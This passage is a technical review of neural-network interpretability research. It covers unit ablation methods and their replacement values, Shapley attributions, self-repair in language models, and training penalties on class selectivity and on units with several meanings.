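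The Shapley ranking was also better at finding groups of units whose removal damages the network than a ranking by the loss from removing each unit alone, as one would expect if single ablations overlook interactions. Zhou and colleagues' greedy search could still miss a pair of duplicate units, because removing the first does not reduce performance.

Ghorbani and Zou expected dropout to make units more redundant. They tested this by training two copies of SqueezeNet, a small network, to classify faces by gender, one with dropout and one without. The copy trained with dropout had Shapley values closer to zero and withstood the loss of its top units better. It could also lose almost half of its units, starting with the lowest-valued. Yet removing its top 30 units still destroyed its performance, so it still depended on a small group of critical units.

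A unit can have a low Shapley value even if what it detects is important. If ten identical units detected cats, they would split the 50 points and get only 5 each. The Shapley value also averages over many networks that have already lost other units, so it doesn't predict the effect of removing one unit from an intact network.

The values also depend on the choice of V, because a unit can help on one set of images and do harm on another. When Ghorbani and Zou scored the SqueezeNet on a set of faces balanced by gender and race, some units had negative values. Removing them raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original test images.

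### What to put in a unit's place

Ghorbani and Zou set each removed unit to its mean activation to preserve the average signal reaching the next layer. Morcos and colleagues had found that setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, even though they calculated a separate mean for every position in a feature map. Amjad and colleagues couldn't reproduce this as a general rule. In their ReLU networks trained with dropout, zero did less damage, particularly in the second layer. When they used a penalty on large weights instead of dropout, the mean sometimes did slightly less damage. The result also varied with the layer and the order in which units were removed.

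The disagreement may arise partly because units have different patterns of activity. Suppose a unit is at zero for 90% of images and at 10 for the rest, so its mean is 1. Fixing it at zero changes nothing for nine images in ten, whereas fixing it at the mean changes its activation for every image. In a cumulative ablation, these small errors can add up. If a unit always varies between 8 and 12, with a mean of 10, fixing it at the mean changes its activation by at most 2, whereas fixing it at zero gives the next layer a value it has never received from that unit.

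Amjad and colleagues point out that fixing a unit at a constant is the same as deleting it and changing the biases in the next layer:

new bias = old bias + (weight from the deleted unit × the constant)

The choice of constant is therefore a choice about how to adjust the rest of the network. Zero leaves the biases as they are.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing an activation. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the input, while spoofing inserts false information. If someone fixed the bed unit at a high value, later layers would get evidence of a bed in every photograph, even one of an airfield. The network might then treat the airfield as a different scene. Alternatively, the bed signal might conflict with signals for runways and aircraft in a way that no training image produced. Training never adjusted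 the later layers for that combination, so they may answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to the information the unit normally carries.

A common alternative to replacing a unit's activation with a constant is resampling, which uses the unit's activation on another, randomly chosen image. The replacement is then always a value the unit actually produces, but it can still be inconsistent with the activations of the other units. For example, a bed detector may be given its activation from a bedroom photograph while the network processes an image of an airfield. Results also vary with the image drawn, so researchers average over several draws.

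Optimal ablation instead searches for the constant that does the least damage. With a as the constant and x as the input, it chooses

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact network's output, M(x, a) is its output with the unit fixed at a, L measures the difference between them, and E averages over inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses and can't be lower than the smallest. The best constant also removes all the information that the unit carried about the input, so any extra damage from using zero, the mean or resampling must be spoofing.

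Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences in which it had to work out which of two people received something. They ablated whole layers and also attention heads, which move information between words. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Spoofing therefore caused most of the damage that the usual methods measured. It could account for a much smaller share in a ReLU image classifier, where many units are often at zero anyway.

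The best constant also depends on the images used to find it. Suppose a researcher chose the constant that best preserved the network's output on bedroom images alone. For the bed unit, this would probably be a high value, and bedroom accuracy would hardly fall. The unit would look unimportant even though the network might now mistake other scenes for bedrooms. To measure a drop in class accuracy fairly, the researcher would have to choose the constant using images from all classes.

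*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce unfamiliar internal states, and that these can be harmless. In other cases they activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, which can make a false explanation of the network appear correct.

### Compensation by later layers

A unit may also look unimportant because later layers compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score of the model's preferred next word. Other late layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the score. The model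 was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of such compensation. They warn against treating a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant, and cite the earlier experiments of Morcos and colleagues as a case where this warning applies.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that language models also compensate when a single attention head is removed, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from a normalization step that rescales the model's combined signal according to its current size. Removing a head usually shrinks that signal, so the step amplifies what is left. Batch normalization can't do this in a trained classifier because it uses fixed averages.

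Some apparent repair may occur because a later layer no longer has anything to cancel. Suppose one layer adds 10 points to a word's score and a later layer routinely subtracts 6 of them. Without the first layer, the second has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 4 points. This looks like 60% repair, although no backup has taken over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this kind of cancellation already exists in the intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other during normal operation in five of seven families of language models. True backups do seem to exist in some cases, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding them by removing components together.

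These results come from language models, in which every layer adds its output to a shared running total. A ResNet's shortcuts work similarly, so compensation is plausible there. AlexNet and VGG have no such shortcuts, so the results are weaker evidence about them.

### Which conclusions each method supports

All of these methods test a network that learned its weights with the units present. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation therefore can't show whether a network needs to learn selective units. For a trained network, the methods support the following conclusions, provided that the replacement value isn't itself causing the damage.

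| Method | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation: remove one unit from the intact network | A large drop means that the trained network relies on the unit. | After a small drop, the unit may be idle, have duplicates or trigger compensation. |
| Cumulative ablation: remove more and more units in a fixed order | The curve shows how much loss the network tolerates in that order. Comparing it with random orders tests whether the ranking identifies important units. | The drop at each step depends on the units already gone, so it doesn't measure one unit's importance. |
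| Grouped ablation: remove a chosen set at once | A larger drop than for random sets of the same size means that the network relies on something in the set. | Some members may be unnecessary, and units outside the set may matter just as much. |
| Averaged ablation: average a unit's contribution over many partly ablated networks | A high value means that the unit often improves performance, even if duplicates hide its effect in the intact network. | The average doesn't reveal whether units duplicate or depend on each other, and many duplicates can each have a low value. |

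## Whether networks need selective units at all

Ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective units. Testing that requires changing what the network learns, which Leavitt and Morcos did in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* by rewarding or penalising selectivity during training.

### Selectivity in the training loss

The class selectivity index is differentiable, which means one can calculate how a small change to any weight would change it. Training can therefore push it up or down in the same way that it pushes down errors. Leavitt and Morcos added it to the usual loss:

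loss = −Σ_c y_c × log(ŷ_c) − α × μ_SI

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. For each class c, y_c is 1 if c is the image's true class and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network assigns to c. The second term contains the network's mean selectivity:

μ_SI = (1/L) × Σ_l [(1/U_l) × Σ_u SI_u]

This averages the index SI_u over the U_l units in each layer l, then averages the results over the L layers. Averaging in two steps stops the later layers, which have more units, from dominating the average. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective.

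The sign of the scale α determines whether training discourages or encourages selectivity, and its magnitude determines how strongly. With α = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds a penalty of 0.35 to the loss, and lowering the mean to 0.22 reduces that penalty by 0.13. With α = +1, the same mean subtracts 0.35 from the loss, so training favours selective units.

### Results of lowering and raising it

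Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting. They used an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. For CIFAR-10, they used a 20-layer ResNet and a version of VGG-16.

| Network | Mean selectivity without the penalty | Mean selectivity with it | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | From 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No reliable change |
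| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

All three designs could do without most of the class selectivity that they normally learn. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that ResNet18 improved because the selectivity it learned on its own had been hurting its performance. But many kinds of penalty help a network that fits its training images too closely, so penalizing a different property may have helped too. An equally strong penalty on some unrelated property would separate the two explanations.

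Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest reward Leavitt and Morcos tried, α = 0.1, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. The losses were steeper in ResNet20, where the reward also left many units dead, outputting zero for every image. Letting a fraction of each negative value through, instead of clipping it to zero, revived these units, but accuracy still collapsed. At α = 0.7, ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, though most of its units still responded to more than 80% of the images. Their high selectivity scores therefore did not come just from outputting zero for most images.

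The effects also depended on layer depth. Penalizing class selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little difference to ResNet20. Penalizing it in only the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse. Class selectivity therefore seems less useful, or more harmful, in early layers.

Rewarding selectivity may hurt accuracy partly because some layers have too few units. Each layer in the first stage of a ResNet18 has 64 units, which isn't enough for each of 200 classes to have its own, and a unit reserved for one class is of little use for the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding selectivity in the last three layers, which have up to 512 units, also hurt accuracy immediately.

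### Whether the selectivity had only moved

A network could satisfy the penalty and still keep the same information about each class. Suppose one unit responds only to cats and another only to dogs. The network could replace them with one unit that carries the sum of the two signals and another that carries their difference plus a constant. Both new units would be less selective, but the next layer could recover the cat signal by adding them. The activation space would still contain directions selective for cats and dogs, but those directions would no longer align with individual units.

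Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which matches combinations of units across two networks. The version they used gives a distance of zero if one layer's activations are a rotated copy of the other's. If the penalty only rotated the activations, a penalised network should be no further from an ordinary one than from another penalised one. In ResNet20, it was further away at every penalty strength, and in ResNet18 at every strength except the weakest, α = −0.1. So the penalty did more than rotate the activations, though this check alone doesn't show that selectivity fell.

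The second check measured that directly by searching each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest class selectivity. These directions were always more selective than the units, as expected from a search that maximized selectivity. But their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had lost some selectivity overall.

The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best directions remained about equally selective however strong the penalty was. The output layer computes each class score as a weighted combination of the units just before it, so if the network classifies well, that combination must itself be a class-selective direction. Near the output, a network can therefore spread selectivity over several units but can't eliminate it.

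A network could also lower the index artificially without rotation, by adding a constant to all of a unit's activations, because the index depends on a ratio. A unit that outputs 10 for cats and 0 for everything else scores 1. If it output 1,000 and 990 instead, it would score 0.005, although the next layer could subtract the 990 and lose nothing. Leavitt and Morcos have evidence that this was not the main explanation. They also measured precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that come from a single class. The penalty lowered precision too, which adding a constant can't do because it doesn't change which images activate the unit most.

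### What a low average leaves possible

A network with low class selectivity can still have units that detect recognisable things. For example, a unit might have an activation of 10 when a photograph shows grass and 0 when it doesn't. If grass appears in 30% of the photographs in the unit's best class and 20% of the others, its average activations are 3 and 2, so its selectivity index is 0.2. The ResNet18 with a mean selectivity of 0.22 could easily contain this perfect grass detector, along with many detectors of fur, stripes or curves. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, uses a curve detector to illustrate what researchers mean by a feature, and few classes of photograph lack curves.

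A layer can also have a low mean even if a few of its units are very selective. If 5% of the units scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.18, the mean would still be about 0.22. Bau and colleagues needed only 20 of 512 units, or 4%, to preserve most of a network's ability to recognise a class.

The results from networks with selectivity near zero are harder to dismiss. A mean of 0.01 implies that a typical unit's average activation is only about 2% higher for its best class than for the others. On CIFAR-10, a wheel detector would respond far more to trucks than to frogs, so it would score much higher. Unless high baseline activation masked their selectivity, these networks probably had few detectors of parts either, and they still came within about 2 points of full accuracy.

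### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos take their results as a warning about how researchers study networks in general. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they argue that the field relies too much on pictures and labels that feel like explanations. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that several methods still produced nearly the same map, so those maps couldn't have been explaining what the network had learned.

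Pictures of single units can mislead in a similar way. If a unit usually responds to images of random noise, a search for the image that activates it most may instead produce a plain grey square. Even an accurate picture wouldn't show that the network uses the unit.

Their remedy is to state claims that could turn out to be false, and they improve one about selective units step by step:

- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
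- If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective units. One can test this, but such units could exist without being useful.
- If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective units should lower accuracy. This concerns cause and effect.
- If selectivity in single units is necessary, ablating units selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. If the network relies on combinations of units instead, removing a slanted direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing the units.

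The last version is much better because it names a rival and describes a result that would favour that rival. It is also about features, which the training experiments didn't measure. Prince and colleagues later tested something close to its first half, using faces, bodies, scenes and words. Zhou and colleagues' random directions don't test the second half, because they were not chosen to represent anything.

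However, the comparison isn't entirely fair to single units. A search over all directions includes the units' own axes, so ablating the direction it finds could do more damage just because the search was wider.

Leavitt and Morcos cite *GAN Dissection* as a good example because Bau and colleagues predicted which objects would disappear from a picture and then checked. They are much less positive about class selectivity in single units, which they suggest may be a misleading distraction.

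### Corrupted and adversarial images

The first training experiments measured accuracy on clean images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used the same penalty and reward but tested the networks on damaged images.

Networks with less selectivity were more accurate on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur. With selectivity reduced at α = −2, ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images rose from 13.5% to 17%, and it improved on all 15 types of corruption. The pattern was similar after adjusting for differences in accuracy on clean images.

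Under adversarial attacks, the result reversed, and networks with more selective units kept more of their accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. Training networks on adversarial images also made their units more selective, while a training method that protects against ordinary corruptions made them less selective. These training effects make it less likely that the results are a side effect of the penalty.

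Leavitt and Morcos explain the trade-off by the number of directions in which activations vary. They counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. In the early layers of ResNet18, less selective networks needed more components, and damage to an image changed their activations along more directions. Adversarial images caused a larger increase than corrupted ones. The units in these networks also reacted more consistently to small changes in the image. An attacker therefore has more directions in which to change the activations and can rely on the units to respond, whereas random damage is unlikely to change them in the most harmful directions.

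Selectivity helped only when attacks were computed against the network. The level of selectivity made no difference on unaltered photographs that other researchers had collected because they fool classifiers.

### The first epoch of training

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is odd that they learn so many. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, by Leavitt, Morcos and three others, offers an explanation based on 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network within the first few thousand training steps. Over the next few epochs, it fell and then levelled off in the first three of the network's four stages, but stayed high in the last. The researchers suggest that the selective units in the first three stages of a trained network are left over from this early phase of training.

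To test whether the early rise matters, they applied a strong penalty, α = −20, to the first three stages. Networks penalized from the start did much worse and hadn't recovered after 60 epochs. Networks penalized only after one to five epochs did almost as well as those trained without the penalty. Since both penalized groups had the penalty later on, the first epoch must account for the difference.

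The researchers propose that an untrained network is close to linear, so its layers carry similar information and later layers can take crude class signals straight from earlier ones through the shortcuts. The activations of early and late layers resembled each other most in the first epochs. But this is a correlation, and the researchers say they don't know how early selectivity helps.

Early selectivity is less critical than they claim. When they removed the penalty on selectivity after four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20, so missing the early rise did no lasting damage. A penalty of α = −1, the strength that suited ResNet18 best, did little harm even when applied from the start. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also made networks worse, which suggests that a network this early in training is sensitive to interference in either direction.

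Leavitt and Morcos's method recalculates the index on each batch of training images, which causes a further problem on ImageNet. A random batch of 256 images covers only about 226 of the 1,000 classes, most of them with a single image. If the researchers used the method unchanged, the penalty mainly discouraged units from responding to one image more than to others. It did lower class selectivity, but it may also have suppressed units for textures or parts, and losing those units could have caused the damage.

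A network may still need selective units in its last stage, where the researchers did not apply the penalty. When they ablated units there, removing the most selective ones first did more damage than removing them in random order, at every point in training. In the earlier stages, removing units in random order did more damage.

### Objects from unfamiliar angles

Selective units may also help networks recognise objects from angles left out of their training, which the usual datasets don't test. In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify both an object and its viewing angle, but left out some combinations of the two. A network might be trained on a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, then tested on a Thunderbird from the side.

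A unit that responds to Thunderbirds helps here only if it responds from every angle. Madan and colleagues therefore scored each unit on two properties. Selectivity uses the same formula as the class index. Invariance is 1 minus the gap between its highest and lowest average activation for that category across viewpoints, with activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a unit that prefers a category, the combined score is

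specialization = √(selectivity × invariance)

Suppose a unit's activation for Thunderbirds ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across five viewpoints, with a mean of 0.82, and its average for other cars is 0.1. Its selectivity is 0.78, its invariance is 0.8 and its specialization is 0.79. A second unit's activation is 0.9 for Thunderbirds from the front, 0.1 from the other four angles and 0.03 for other cars. Its selectivity is 0.79, but its invariance is only 0.2 and its specialization 0.40. Selectivity alone doesn't distinguish these units, although only the first would help recognize a Thunderbird from a new angle. Madan and colleagues scored units that prefer a viewpoint in the same way, swapping the roles of car model and viewpoint.

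When the training images covered more combinations of category and viewpoint, with the total number of images unchanged, both specialization in the last convolutional layer and accuracy on the missing combinations rose. Using two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, also raised both compared with a single shared network. Doubling the width of the shared network did not close the gap, so the extra units in the separate networks were not the reason.

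This evidence is weaker than Leavitt and Morcos's in one respect, because Madan and colleagues changed the data and the network's design but did not directly change specialization. Either change could have improved accuracy in some other way. But on familiar combinations, the shared networks did as well as the separate ones or slightly better, despite having less specialized units. So if the benefit of specialization is real, it would not show up in test accuracy on familiar kinds of image, which Leavitt and Morcos first measured.

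Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found a similar pattern, again a correlation, in convolutional networks and a transformer. They trained each network on 50 objects, showing it some from every angle and others from only a narrow range. For objects shown from a narrow range, accuracy at new angles was higher when active units near the output responded alike at new and familiar angles. For objects shown from every angle, accuracy was near its maximum whether or not the units responded alike across angles.

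These results conflict less with the training experiments than they appear to, because both groups measured units just before the output, where Leavitt and Morcos found that their penalty could not remove selective directions.

### Training for units with one meaning

More recent research focuses less on classes than on whether a unit has one meaning or several. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe units with several meanings, called polysemantic units, as a major obstacle to explaining networks, so it would be useful to know whether training a network to have fewer of them worsens its performance.

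The evidence so far comes mostly from language models. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) respond to a proposal by Wang and colleagues that suppressing single-meaning units improves models. They say the proposal relied on comparing models of different sizes, using an indirect measure based on each unit's input weights and bias. Yan and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size. The two largest GPT-2 models they tested scored higher than a smaller one, but GPT-Neo, which is larger still, scored lower than all three.

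They then encouraged single-meaning units during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They added a penalty on correlated activations to the usual loss, on the theory that units sharing several concepts will have correlated activity. GPT-3.5 judged whether the models' answers met each dataset's criteria. The results on a dataset about toxic language were as follows.

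| Model | Preference training alone | With a penalty on correlated activations | With a penalty on large activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 56% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30% | 43% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56% | 57% | 58% |

The penalty on correlations helped both Llama 2 models considerably but barely changed the result for Llama 3. It also improved on preference training alone for all three models on the other two datasets, which covered flattery and reframing negative thoughts.

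However, uncorrelated activations don't guarantee units with one meaning. Yan and colleagues measured how similar a layer's activations were for different inputs. Rotating the activation space leaves those similarities unchanged, even though it turns single-meaning units into mixtures, as in the rotation test on AlexNet. The improvement is therefore good evidence for making activations more varied, but it might have been the same if every unit had several meanings.

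Hesse and colleagues provide more direct evidence for image classifiers. They replaced the unit that responded to both clocks and cauliflower with three units, and the network's output stayed the same, so the classifier did not need one unit to respond to both. But a network with a fixed number of units cannot add more, and if it stores features in superposition, giving each unit a single meaning could force it to drop some features.
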